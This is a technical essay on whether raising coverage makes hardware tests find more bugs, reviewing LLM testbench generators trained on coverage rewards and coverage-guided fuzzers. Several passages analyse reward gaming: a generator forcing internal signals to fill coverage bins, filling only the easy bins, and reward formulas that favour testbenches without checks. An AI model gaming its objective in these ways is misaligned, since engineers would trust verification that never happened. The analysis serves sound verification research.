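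Coverage is not always a worse predictor of bug detection when it is very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes say that some older studies found a relationship between the two only at very high coverage, and that their own test suites rarely reached that range. Their results therefore can't show how much the last few percent of coverage help detect bugs.

The causal form of Goodhart's law occurs when someone raises the metric without improving whatever made it correlate with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

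The amount of testing can link coverage to bug finding in the same way. A random test usually needs a few hundred cycles to fill all 20 cells of the FIFO's cross of occupancy and operation, and it visits most cells many times, with different data and with the oldest word in different entries. A directed test can also score 100% by visiting each cell once, in 20 cycles. If the cross also recorded which entry holds the oldest word, it would have 80 cells. The directed test would fill only 20 of them, while a random test of a thousand cycles would fill nearly all.

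Chen and colleagues suggest that developers who want to write effective tests may end up with larger suites, higher coverage and better bug detection, without any one of these causing the others. A generator optimized only for coverage would lack that common cause, the intent to write effective tests.

A more direct causal failure is to change the metric itself, as a teacher might by changing students' grades. Teams can do this to coverage by adding waivers or lowering thresholds. It can also happen by accident. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that a fuzzer triggered a memory-corrupting bug in a thermostat's firmware, the software built into the device. Firmware lacks the protections that would contain the corruption, and exploiting the bug accounted for more than 35% of the measured coverage. Someone reading only the coverage figure would have mistaken that share for broader testing, but it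 disappeared when the researchers removed the bug and repeated the runs.

In the adversarial form, someone with a different goal exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A generator whose only reward is coverage has a similar incentive. If it can edit the FIFO's testbench, it could use SystemVerilog's `force` statement, which overrides a signal during simulation, to set the occupancy counter to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. This would fill all five occupancy bins without storing any words in the FIFO.

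### Easy bins and hard bins

By filling the easy bins first, a generator can produce a misleading coverage score without tampering with anything.

A coverage model has 100 bins with equal weight. Ninety are easy to fill, and each hides a bug with probability 0.001. Ten are hard to fill, and each hides a bug with probability 0.1. Assume for now that filling a bin always exposes its bug. The expected number of bugs is then:

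- easy bins: 90 × 0.001 = 0.09
- hard bins: 10 × 0.1 = 1.00
- total: 1.09

Filling the easy bins gives 90% coverage but finds only about 8% of the expected bugs (0.09 ÷ 1.09). If the bugs are independent, this lowers the chance that the design contains at least one bug from 68% to 65%.

A set of tests that fills 90 bins at random fills nine of the hard bins on average and finds 90% of the expected bugs. A researcher who studied many such test suites would find that coverage predicted bug finding very well. That finding would be correct for those suites but badly wrong for the generator, even though the design, the bins and the bugs are the same and only the choice of which bins to fill has changed. Equal weights favor filling easy bins, because an easy bin adds as much to the score as a hard one and takes less work to fill.

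The obvious remedy is for engineers to put the hard bins in their own coverpoint and give it a larger weight, which they could do because SystemVerilog lets them weight coverpoints and crosses. With a weight of 1 for each easy bin, the score changes as follows.

| Weight of each hard bin | Score after filling the 90 easy bins | Share of expected bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 47% | 8% |
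| 100 | 8% | 8% |

With a weight of 100 on each hard bin, the score matches the share of bugs found for any selection of bins, because a hard bin is 100 times as likely as an easy one to hide a bug.

But to set these weights, the team would need to know how likely each bin is to hide a bug, which is much of what they are testing to find out. Suppose they give ten bins a weight of 100 and the other ninety a weight of 1, but only five of the ten risky bins are among those with the higher weight. A generator that fills only the ten heavily weighted bins scores 92% but finds 46% of the expected bugs. The weighted score is better than the plain one was, but still far too high.

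Records from earlier projects are of limited use for estimating the risk of any single easy bin. All ninety easy bins together would produce about one bug in every eleven projects, so a team would need a very long record, and the designs would probably have changed by the time it had one.

Bins that are harder to fill are not reliably riskier either. Random stimulus takes far longer to fill a FIFO with 1,024 entries than one with four, but the logic that handles a full buffer may be no more complicated in the larger one. If all 100 bins in the example were equally risky, filling the 90 easy ones would find 90% of the expected bugs, and the unweighted score would be right. Arm roughly weights its functional bins by sorting them into tiers, based on engineers' judgement about which ones matter.

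### A generator that fills every bin

A defender of coverage could reply that closure requires filling every bin. A generator that truly fills all 100 must fill the ten hard ones too, and in the example it then finds every bug, whatever the order or the weights. This good reply favours a target of 100% over 90% or 95%. When the generator in the example reaches 90%, OpenTitan's intermediate target for code coverage, nearly all of the expected bugs are still undiscovered.

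The reply holds only if the hard bins stay in the count. If the team waives all ten as too difficult, coverage rises to 100% even though the tests have found only 8% of the expected bugs. The generator also has to fill the bins by driving the design's inputs, not by forcing its internal signals.

The reply also holds only if one visit to a bin is enough to expose a bug there. A bug in a hard bin might appear in only one visit out of 20, because it also depends on something the bin does not record. A generator that moves on after its first hit would then have a 5% chance of exposing the bug, while a hundred independent visits would give a 99% chance with the same coverage. The suites that Chen and colleagues cut down may have detected fewer bugs partly for this reason, since they still ran every line but ran many of them less often. SystemVerilog can require a minimum number of hits before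 a bin counts as covered. This helps if the visits differ, but a generator could satisfy the rule by repeating the same sequence.

The reply is therefore strongest for bins so narrow that any visit triggers the bug, such as the cell that exposes the faulty FIFO's dropped word. A generator that fills all 20 cells through the FIFO's inputs will trigger that bug, but the team still needs a checker that detects it.

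## How do learned generators use coverage as their objective?

Researchers use two methods, which some teams combine, to make language models raise coverage. In the first, the model writes a testbench, a simulator measures the coverage, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-coverage testbenches more likely. In the second, the weights stay fixed, and a program runs each test the model writes, sends back the coverage report and prompts the model for a better test. Training changes what the model writes for every later design, while the loop improves only the tests for the current design.

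### A task without checkers

In much of this work, the model is asked only for stimulus. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. One of its tasks is to write stimulus "without any logic to check the output" of the design. Writing a checker is a separate task, and all eight model configurations in the comparison scored lower on it than on stimulus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved 25% of the single-turn stimulus problems and 6% of the checker problems.

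This division of labor is reasonable in itself, since an engineer can add a checker to stimulus that a model wrote. It also suits automated training, because a simulator can measure coverage on any design that compiles, whereas measuring a checker's quality requires a design known to be correct and some known to be faulty.

### Learning from examples and from pairs

The simplest way to train for coverage is by imitation. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 4 billion weights, using a 30-billion-weight model as the teacher. They paired weak draft testbenches with repaired versions, kept a repair only if it raised coverage by a minimum amount, and trained the small model to reproduce the repairs that raised coverage most. In the first of three stages, the teacher wrote both the drafts and the repairs. The small model wrote the drafts in the second stage,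 and both the drafts and the repairs in the third. Producing the examples took 420,000 simulator calls.

They tested the trained model on 83 designs from the benchmark by Pinckney and colleagues, each with a coverage target that engineers had set. A trial passes if the model reaches the target within three revisions. The small model's pass rate rose from 28.4% to 69.2%, above its teacher's 63.9%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues state that they address only coverage, not detecting bugs with assertions.

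*TB or Not TB* (Nadimi, Filom and colleagues, 2025) uses preference training instead. Each of its 182,870 examples pairs two testbenches for the same design, ranked by the average of their code, branch and functional coverage. Training makes the higher-scoring testbench more likely relative to the other, and the effect is stronger when the gap between their scores is larger.

Functional coverage is a problem as a training objective because the model writes its own bins. Nadimi and colleagues warn that the functional coverage in their results shows only that a model can write bins that compile, yet functional coverage makes up a third of the score that ranks the training pairs. The seven-cycle FIFO test scores 100% on nine separate bins for occupancy and operation, but 35% on the 20-cell cross. Two testbenches with this same stimulus could therefore differ by about 22 points in the average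 score, and training would favor the one with the easier bins.

### Coverage as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, applied this to the small model from *LLM4Cov*. Their reward for a testbench is:

- 1 + coverage, if the run produces a valid coverage report
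- 0 otherwise

Coverage is a fraction between 0 and 1. A testbench that fails to compile scores 0, one that runs and covers 40% scores 1.40, and one that reaches full coverage scores 2.

The formula doesn't account for whether a testbench checks the design's output. The faulty FIFO drops a word when a read and a write arrive together on a full buffer. One testbench for it covers 92% of the code and has a scoreboard that detects the missing word, while another covers 96% but has no checks.

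- with the scoreboard: 1 + 0.92 = 1.92
- without any checks: 1 + 0.96 = 1.96

The testbench that cannot detect the bug gets the higher reward, because the formula has no term for checking outputs. The first testbench's reward would fall to 0 if its scoreboard stopped the simulation on finding the error and the simulator produced no valid coverage report as a result. Other groups use similar formulas. *CovR* (Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda, 2026) puts 85% of the weight on coverage and the rest on format and compilation.

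To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a method from *DAPO* (2025) that compares several answers to the same prompt. The model writes four testbenches for a design, and the training program calculates for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes testbenches with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of the four testbenches have a scoreboard and cover 92%, and the other two have no checks and cover 96%. The average reward is 1.94 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the testbenches with scoreboards get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, even a small difference in coverage can strongly train the generator away from testbenches with scoreboards.

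If all four testbenches reach 100% coverage, they all get a reward of 2, and a group with equal rewards does not change the weights. Training would then favor neither the testbenches with scoreboards nor those without. Checks do not have to reduce coverage, but they make the code longer, which gives the model more chances to write something that fails to compile and loses the entire reward.

### Repairing the weakest draft

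Each round of CHORUS training also teaches the model to revise. After the simulator scores the drafts for a design, the draft with the lowest reward goes back to the model with its error messages or coverage report. The model writes a group of revisions, and the simulator scores them with the same formula. A single update then uses both the drafts and the revisions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues chose the weakest draft because a nearly complete one leaves few bins for a revision to reach. When they instead trained on repairs of the strongest draft, the pass rate dropped from 84.3% to 63.1% between updates 400 and 600, then recovered to 82.7% by the end. Training on the weakest draft avoided the drop and finished at 85.5%. Since they ran each version only once, the drop might not happen again.

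After 1,000 updates, which took about 100 GPU-hours, the pass rate on the 83 designs had risen from 69.2% to 85.5%. With five trials per design, that is an increase from 287 to 355 passes out of 415, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Mean coverage rose from 90.4% to 95.9%. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion weights, passed 74.5% of trials under the same conditions. The small model also needed less help, with 74.9% of its first drafts meeting the target, up from 50.6%.

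### Combining three models

The researchers repeated this training from each of the three stages of *LLM4Cov*. The three resulting models had nearly the same pass rate, between 84.6% and 85.8%, but succeeded on different designs. Picking the best model for each design in hindsight would give a pass rate of 90.8%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to get closer to that rate with a single model.

The method that took the least compute was to average the weights of the three models, which needs no further training. This raised the pass rate to 86.7%, but mean coverage fell from 95.8–95.9% to 94.9%.

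The pass rate and mean coverage can move in opposite directions because the pass rate ignores how far each trial is from its target. If the target is 95% and two trials reach 94% and 90%, neither passes and the mean is 92%. If they reach 96% and 80% instead, one passes but the mean falls to 88%. On one of the benchmark's designs, a circuit that converts between color formats with a target of 95%, the averaged model passed three of five trials, each by only 0.6 points.

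Over the whole benchmark, the averaged model passed four more of the 415 trials than the best of the three models it came from. A team choosing between them by pass rate would pick the averaged model, even though it exercises slightly less of the average design.

The other method was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The model from the last stage was the student, and the other two were its teachers. For each training design, all three wrote testbenches and the simulator scored them. If a teacher's best testbench had a higher coverage-based reward than the student's best, the student learned from that teacher. Otherwise the program skipped the design.

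Distillation gave the student ten more passes, raising its pass rate to 88.0%, with mean coverage at 96.0%. An equal amount of further reinforcement learning slightly lowered the pass rate, to 85.1%. With one training run per method, these smaller differences are much less certain than the rise from 69.2% to 85.5%.

### What the new stimulus does

A model could raise coverage with stimulus that exercises more code but is useless for finding bugs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined the coverage gains in three designs and found that in all three, the models raised coverage by driving the design's inputs rather than by forcing its internal signals.

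One design is a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image by comparing the pixels in a 3 × 3 window. It needs nine valid pixels on consecutive clock cycles to fill the window, and the pixels must differ or the result is zero. Before distillation, the student model turned the "valid" signal off between pixels. This reset the filter's pixel counter, so the window never filled. These testbenches compiled and ran, but some reached only 67.4% coverage, and the model missed the target of 100% in all five trials. The averaged and distilled models kept the signal on while changing the pixels, and reached full coverage every time.

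This stimulus is meaningful because a test that never fills the window cannot find a bug in the edge calculation. But the stimulus may not have been hard to find. A random test that turned the "valid" signal on in half of all cycles would fill the window after about 1,000 cycles on average, and the researchers compared their models only with other language models.

The cache is a better example of difficult stimulus. It has 256 lines and marks any that hold changed data as dirty. To read from a dirty line, a test must write the line, change it with a second write to a matching address, and then read from a matching address. Purely random addresses would seldom match. The cache must also stay enabled throughout, because disabling it erases the record of which lines are valid or dirty.

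One of the student's drafts disabled the cache between operations, and another kept it enabled but used only one of the two kinds of write. The student reached full coverage in one trial out of five, while the averaged and distilled models did so in all five. Losing changed data is a serious cache fault, and a test has to reach this state to expose it. A checker would still have to compare the data read back with the data written.

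The gain on the color converter looks less useful. That circuit calculates colors using a table of 256 reciprocals, each 25 bits wide. The student filled the table with consecutive numbers that left the upper bits at zero, and the distilled model added random values that toggled those bits. Neither set of numbers is a table of reciprocals, so the circuit was calculating colors from meaningless constants. Such a test can still reveal a stuck wire if a reference model uses the same table, but it is weak evidence that the converter gets real colors right. Toggle coverage does not distinguish between a test that can find stuck wires and one that checks real colors.

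The gains from CHORUS thus include stimulus an engineer would want. Zhang, Lu and colleagues leave the rest of the testbench, including assertions and scoreboards, to future work.

### AgentDV's seven stages

Loops can produce more of the testbench, because a program can combine the model's tests with code from other sources. Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDV*, built one that starts from the RTL, the specification and a register map. The map is a machine-readable list of the registers through which software controls the design, with their addresses, starting values and access rules. AgentDV works in seven stages:

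1. Analyze: conventional tools extract the design's ports, bus interface and registers.
2. Plan: the language model reads the specification and the register list, and writes a verification plan.
3. Build: templates turn the register map into a software copy of the registers, along with basic tests such as whether each register starts with the right value.
4. Test: the language model writes a test for each item in the plan, usually 10 to 20 in total, and the simulator runs them.
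5. Measure: AgentDV calculates line, branch and toggle coverage and marks the code that no test has reached.
6. Iterate: the language model sees the marked code and writes one new test per round.
7. Report: AgentDV produces a summary, a report on each failure and a log.

The Build stage provides real checks. When a test reads a register with checking turned on, the expected value comes from the software copy of the register, so the language model cannot invent it. The checks would miss an error in the register map if the design contained the same error, and they cover only what software can read through the registers.

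In the Iterate stage, AgentDV keeps a new test only if it runs and adds coverage. If the test crashes, the language model gets the error message and one more attempt. If a register check fails, AgentDV keeps the failure as a finding, because the design does not match the register map. The loop ends after five rounds, or after two in a row that add no coverage.

This rule keeps the test suite small, but it can discard useful tests. On the faulty FIFO, the twelve-cycle test already covers every line and branch. The five-cycle test that triggers the bug would add neither line nor branch coverage, so AgentDV would drop it unless it toggled a new bit or failed a register check. Nothing in the loop would prompt the language model to write such a test either, because the loop shows the model only code that no test has reached. Chen and colleagues found that in software, too, tests that add no coverage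 can still detect bugs.

Goli and colleagues tried three language models on nine designs, four of them from OpenTitan. The averages were:

| Language model | Pass rate | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 74.5% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 60.6% | 64.9% | 76.7% |

Claude had the highest average on all three measures. When it had to write everything from a single prompt, without AgentDV, it produced no working test environment for any of the nine designs, so the loop and its templates help.

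A team that looks only at pass rate and branch coverage can think a design is nearly finished when much of its code has not run. On one design that performs AES encryption, Claude's tests had a 100% pass rate and 93.1% branch coverage, but only 37.0% line coverage. They exercised the registers and control logic, while much of the encryption logic stayed idle. Running that logic requires loading a key, loading the data, starting the engine, waiting, and reading the result. AgentDV could identify the unreached code but could not fully activate it, because its tests work through individual registers.

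### What AgentDV's pass rate measures

Goli and colleagues run the tests on "clean RTL", a design they presume to be correct, and calculate the pass rate as the share of runnable tests that finish without a failed check. They exclude tests that crash, so a language model would score 100% if 12 of its 15 tests crashed and the other three passed.

If the design is correct, a failed check means the test expected the wrong behavior. A low pass rate therefore means many false alarms, each of which engineers have to investigate. On a design that computes authentication codes, 36% of Claude's runnable tests passed. Qwen's pass rate was higher, at 73%, but its tests covered 39.5% of lines, compared with 61.3% for Claude's.

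A high pass rate does not show that the tests would catch a bug, because a test with no checks passes on correct and faulty designs alike. To measure fault detection, the researchers would have had to run the tests on faulty designs, which their three metrics do not include.

When AgentDV is evaluated on clean RTL, a failed check counts as a mistake in the test and lowers the pass rate. In ordinary use on a new design, AgentDV records the same failure as a finding about the hardware. Nobody knows yet whether the new design is correct, so the fault could be in the test or the hardware, and an engineer still has to decide which.

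### Loops that start from the specification

Spec2Cov, the loop by Lowe and colleagues, first gives the language model, GPT-4o, only the specification and the list of ports. The model writes a constrained-random test, which the simulator runs with 20 seeds. Spec2Cov adds the design's code to the prompt only when it starts working on coverage gaps. It then randomly picks a module with unreached lines, marks those lines and prompts the model for tests that reach them. It typically requests five tests at a time, continues from the one with the highest coverage, and stops at 100% coverage or after 20 rounds.

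Lowe and colleagues sensibly delay showing the code because a model that sees it early may adopt the designer's mistakes. A language model that had read only the FIFO's specification might well test a simultaneous read and write on a full buffer, since the specification has a rule for that case. But Spec2Cov measures only line coverage, so its selection step would not reward that test for reaching the case. Reading the specification also helps less when the model generates only stimulus, because the model then doesn't use the specification to determine the correct result.

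Spec2Cov reached a geometric mean of 91.47% line coverage across 26 designs, after merging the results of several independent runs. Neither this figure nor the pass rates for Spec2Cov, CHORUS and AgentDV measure how many bugs were found. In Spec2Cov, a test passes if it compiles and simulates, which about half of first attempts did. In CHORUS, a pass means that the testbench reached a coverage target, and in AgentDV it means that no check failed on a design presumed correct.

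Vedantam's loop comes closest to making correctness part of the goal. It stops early only if coverage is at least 98% and a scoreboard has found no data errors. It takes the coverage figure from the simulator's report, never from text the language model generates. On a bridge between two on-chip buses, it raised functional coverage from 67.4% to 100%.

However, the scoreboard runs on a fixed set of inputs that Vedantam wrote, not on the language model's tests. A generated test could fill the last bin while the design corrupted the data, and the loop would still stop and report success. Vedantam acknowledges this gap and checked one generated FIFO test by hand with a separate monitor. All 463 checks passed, but the loop does not yet apply that monitor to generated tests.

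## Does optimizing coverage directly find more bugs?

A few research groups have deliberately raised coverage and counted the faults the resulting tests found. These experiments are better evidence about learned generators than a correlation is, because coverage was the goal from the start. When coverage was the only goal, the tests often found no more faults than random tests did, and sometimes far fewer. Coverage guidance helped most where random tests could not reach the faulty logic, or where something besides coverage also steered the tests toward bugs.

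### Directed tests and random tests of equal size

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, makes a detailed comparison using seven software controllers. Four are parts of cockpit displays and flight guidance systems from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, one is a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two belong to an infusion pump. The controllers work much like RTL. On each step, they read their inputs, calculate every internal variable once and produce their outputs.

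Aviation standards often require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Much like Edelman's stricter form of condition coverage, it requires each input to a decision to change the result on its own at least once. For the FIFO's condition `write && !full`, a test needs a write when there is room, no write when there is room, and a write when the buffer is full.

Gay and colleagues generated tests for such cases with a model checker, a tool that searches a system's possible behavior for a violation of a given claim. For each case, they gave it the claim that the case never occurs. If the case could occur, the model checker returned a sequence of inputs that produced it, and they used that sequence as a test. Together, these tests reached the highest possible coverage.

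Many of the tests overlapped, so the researchers went through them in random order and kept only those that added coverage. They did this 50 times for each controller and metric. For each resulting suite, they drew a second suite with the same total number of steps from a pool of 1,000 random tests. To compare the two, they made 250 copies of each controller, planted one fault in each copy, and counted how many each suite detected.

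The table gives the median results for MC/DC when the checks compared only the controller's outputs with correct values.

| Controller | MC/DC coverage of directed tests | Faults found by directed tests | Faults found by random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
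| Cockpit display 2 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 91.9% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 92.4% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 91.3% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics controllers, the random tests found more faults than tests with complete or nearly complete coverage. An earlier study, *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation* (Staats, Gay and colleagues, 2012), examined those four controllers and the docking controller. It also found that tests generated for coverage were less effective than random tests of the same size.

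The directed tests did much better than the random tests on the docking controller and the infusion pump. Large parts of these systems run only after a specific sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produce. Even the full pool of 1,000 random tests covered only 49% of the docking controller's MC/DC cases. The model checker could compute the necessary inputs, but its tests still missed more than half of the faults in all three systems.

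Holding the size fixed is fairer here than in the correlation studies, because Gay and colleagues were comparing two ways of producing tests. If anything, it favors the directed tests, because random tests take almost no effort to generate, and a team that can also run them quickly would run more of them.

### Faults that never reached an output

The directed tests on the first cockpit display did trigger most of the faults. When Gay and colleagues checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the same tests found 88.6% of the faults instead of 18.6%. So for about 70% of the faults, the tests produced a wrong value inside the controller but no wrong output. Few teams could check this thoroughly, because they would need a correct value for every variable at every step.

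Gay and colleagues blame this on how the tests were made. The model checker tended to return short tests that changed only a few inputs and left the others at zero or false. Such a test reaches the case it was generated for, then ends before an error can reach an output. On the FIFO, it might write a single word of zeros and stop. Even reading that word back would not reveal a data wire stuck at zero. The random tests were up to ten steps long and varied every input, so more errors reached an output.

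The researchers warn of tools "satisfying the letter of what is expected in testing, but not the spirit", but they don't fault the tools for doing what their users asked.

They also tried a stricter metric called observable MC/DC, which counts a case only if its effect can reach an output. Fallah and colleagues applied roughly the same idea to statements rather than decisions. Directed tests targeting this metric, with only the outputs checked, found more planted faults than random tests of equal size on all seven controllers. On the first cockpit display, they found 90.5% of the faults, up from 18.6% when the target was ordinary MC/DC.

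Much of that improvement came from longer suites, though. On the same controller, random suites found 83.5% of the faults when matched in size to the new tests and 36.0% when matched to the old ones. The new tests therefore beat equally large random suites by 7 points, a useful gain but much smaller than the 72-point rise. The stricter metric is also harder to satisfy, and on the docking controller even the model checker reached only 51% coverage.

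### Real faults in the infusion pump

Planted faults can be unrepresentative of real ones, so Gay and colleagues also used earlier versions of the two infusion pump controllers, which contained seven and three real faults. They generated the directed tests from the faulty code, as a team that did not yet know about the faults would.

Directed tests had been much better than random tests at finding planted faults in the prescription controller, but they did worse on the real faults when the checks covered only outputs. In that case, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. When the checks included internal variables, 46.0% of the directed tests failed, compared with 34.4% of the random tests. The directed tests were again reaching faults but ending before the errors showed up in an output.

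Most of the real faults were also omissions. For example, the prescription controller had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. A generator that works through the code has no code to target for such faults, just as it had none for the FIFO's missing `read` term.

These percentages are a rough measure because they count failing tests, not faults found. On the alarm controller, about 94% of random tests failed, mostly because of a single fault that made the controller miss any alarm present on the first step. Tests generated for observable MC/DC failed 40.4% of the time there, but this does not show that they exposed fewer faults, because one failing test is enough to reveal a fault.

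### Choosing among random tests

Gay and colleagues also used coverage in a weaker role, to filter random tests. They kept only the tests that added coverage and compared the resulting suites with unfiltered random suites of equal size. On the avionics controllers, the filtered suites usually found slightly more planted faults, and the largest gain was 13%. On the docking controller and the infusion pump, where random tests could not reach much of the code, filtering made little difference, and it rarely reduced the number of faults found.

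On the first cockpit display, the filtered tests and the directed tests both had 100% MC/DC coverage, but the filtered tests found 34.7% of the faults and the directed tests found 18.6%. The filtered suites do not seem to have been larger, since random suites matched to them in size found 34.3% of the faults, slightly less than the 36.0% found by random suites matched in size to the directed tests.

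Gay and colleagues conclude that the way a tool generates tests matters more than the metric it maximizes. Language models are very different from model checkers, and one trained on human testbenches may vary its inputs and read back the values it writes because those testbenches do. But a coverage reward doesn't encourage either practice, and the 2015 experiments can't show how much of this behavior would remain after training with one.

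### Fuzzers with the feedback switched off

Comparing a model checker with random tests changes the whole generator at once. Hardware fuzzers offer a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can switch off the coverage feedback and leave everything else alone. (Not all of them have it to begin with. Of the 52 hardware fuzzers that Murali and colleagues reviewed, some aim for a chosen part of the design by estimating how far away each test is, and a few use no feedback from running the tests.)

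To measure the effect on bugs, researchers need designs in which they know where the bugs are. Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Encarsia*, surveyed 177 bugs in open-source processors that use the RISC-V instruction set and found that all of them fit two patterns:

- A signal mix-up is the use of the wrong signal. In a processor called Ibex, a designer used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one, which gave software access to protected debugging registers.
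- A broken conditional is a decision that gives the wrong result in some cases. The faulty FIFO's missing `read` term would be one.

The paper's tool, also called Encarsia, copies these patterns into a working processor. It swaps the sources of two randomly chosen signals, or removes or alters a case in a decision. A formal tool then proves that some program would behave differently because of the bug. Without this check, a fuzzer could be unfairly marked down for missing a bug that has no visible effect.

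Bölcskei and colleagues ran three fuzzers on the resulting bugs. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz generate programs in the same way but use different coverage metrics as feedback. Cascade generates programs differently and uses no coverage feedback. According to the project's own summary, *Encarsia*, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 41.67% of the bugs and Cascade found 40%, but Cascade was much faster. When the researchers switched off coverage feedback in DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, both found exactly the same bugs as before.

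The researchers limit this conclusion to the structural metrics that current fuzzers use. Their untested hypothesis is that nearly any program raises coverage on a modern processor because so many connected parts work at the same time. A fuzzer that keeps every input that raises coverage would then keep almost everything, so the feedback would no longer separate promising inputs from ordinary ones.

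This result is based on a small number of bugs. Bölcskei and colleagues list only two processors, Rocket and BOOM, for the runs with and without feedback. Each has 30 bugs, so 41.67% is 25 out of 60. The researchers also published a 30-minute version of the experiment for others to repeat. In it, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz detect three bugs that they missed in the original runs, probably because some of the supporting software versions differ. Three bugs out of 60 is 5 percentage points, three times the gap between Cascade and the other two fuzzers. The comparison between runs with and without feedback is more reliable, because the same three bugs change in both.

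Apart from those three bugs, the researchers expect the 30-minute runs to reproduce the published results. This suggests another reason feedback made no difference. The fuzzers may have found the easy bugs almost immediately, before feedback had much time to work, and could not have found most of the others at all. Some of the missed bugs involve instructions that the fuzzers never generate, even with feedback. The fuzzers missed others because their rules for discarding tests that resemble known bugs are too broad.

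A third group of missed bugs would be a better test of coverage guidance. These bugs depend on rare internal situations, such as a full buffer that causes the processor to discard a value, which is essentially the FIFO's bug. A metric that recorded the buffer being full during a simultaneous read and write could steer a fuzzer toward such a bug, but the metrics in these two fuzzers did not.

Other fuzzing research is more favorable to hardware feedback. In *GenHuzz*, a language model writes processor instructions and learns from the hardware's responses through reinforcement learning. The fuzzer reached higher coverage than four others with fewer tests, found all the bugs known from earlier studies, and uncovered 10 new vulnerabilities. But it changed the program generator as well as the feedback, and Bölcskei and colleagues found that the choice of starting programs strongly affects which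 bugs a fuzzer detects. The gain in bugs could come from better programs, better feedback or both.

### Guidance from coverage and from past bugs

*When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents ChipFuzzer, a two-stage fuzzer built around a language model. The paper also reports an experiment that separates coverage guidance from another kind of guidance.

The coverage stage starts from lines of the processor's code that no test has executed. ChipFuzzer looks up the stored test that came closest to reaching them, and the language model identifies what that test lacked, such as a register value or an interrupt, and rewrites it. In one example, the target lines run only when a small cache of address translations is full and its replacement policy has selected entry 5. Random changes to a program would rarely produce this state, but the model could infer which memory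 accesses to make and in what order.

The bug stage uses the same procedure with different targets. Wang and colleagues collected 128 bug fixes from open-source RISC-V processors, and ChipFuzzer directs its tests at code that resembles the code in those fixes. It prioritizes cache logic, for instance, because about a fifth of the fixes were there. Finally, the language model merges tests from the two stages into new ones.

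Wang and colleagues tested the stages separately and together on 90 Encarsia bugs. The table shows their detection rates as counts and includes three existing fuzzers for comparison. The coverage figures are for RocketCore only, but the bugs come from three processors.

| Fuzzer | Condition coverage on RocketCore | Bugs found out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without guidance | 61.4% | 0 |
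| ChipFuzzer, coverage stage only | 88.1% | 5 (5.6%) |
| ChipFuzzer, bug stage only | not reported | 35 (38.9%) |
| ChipFuzzer, both stages | 89.2% | 55 (61.1%) |
| TheHuzz | 72.2% | 33 (36.7%) |
| Cascade | 79.3% | 36 (40%) |
| BMCFuzz | 80.1% | 36 (40%) |

The coverage stage alone beat all three existing fuzzers on coverage but found about a seventh as many bugs. A team choosing among these four by coverage would have picked the worst at finding bugs. Adding the bug stage raised coverage by only 1.1 points but increased the number of bugs found from 5 to 55.

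The number of tests may explain part of this. ChipFuzzer needed 645 tests to reach 75% condition coverage on RocketCore, whereas TheHuzz needed 17,126. ChipFuzzer is more efficient at reaching coverage, as Wang and colleagues point out, but with so few tests it may have missed bugs that appear only after repeated visits to the same target. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the fuzzers with equal numbers of tests.

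Coverage guidance still helped the bug stage, which found 35 bugs without it and 55 with it. The two stages run separately found at most 40 bugs between them, so at least 15 of the 55 were bugs that neither stage found alone. The coverage stage probably supplied tests that put the processor into unusual states, and the bug stage supplied something worth checking in those states. Much of the gain may come from the step that merges tests, which needs tests from both stages. The experiment did not include a version that ran both stages without merging, so it can't show how much merging contributed.

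The success of the bug stage may also depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues made sure that none of the 90 bugs was among their 128 past fixes, but the two sets are similar. Encarsia imitates patterns from bugs in open-source RISC-V processors, including signal mix-ups, and 85 of the 128 fixes involved mistakes with signals. Guidance from past bugs would probably help less on a design with new kinds of faults, such as those caused by a misread specification.

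### CovR's reward

The learned generators in the previous section were trained or prompted for coverage, but their developers mostly did not count bugs. Abdelatty and colleagues did so for CovR, which writes stimulus and leaves the checks to other systems. They first trained small language models on 16,514 examples, most with high coverage, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = format × (0.02 + compile × (0.13 + 0.85 × coverage))

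"Format" is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 if not. "Compile" is 1 if the testbench compiles and runs, and "coverage" is the average code coverage as a fraction. Because the terms are nested, a testbench earns nothing for coverage unless it also runs. The possible rewards include:

- wrong format: 0
- right format, but does not run: 0.02
- runs and covers 40%: 0.02 + 0.13 + 0.34 = 0.49
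- runs and covers everything: 1

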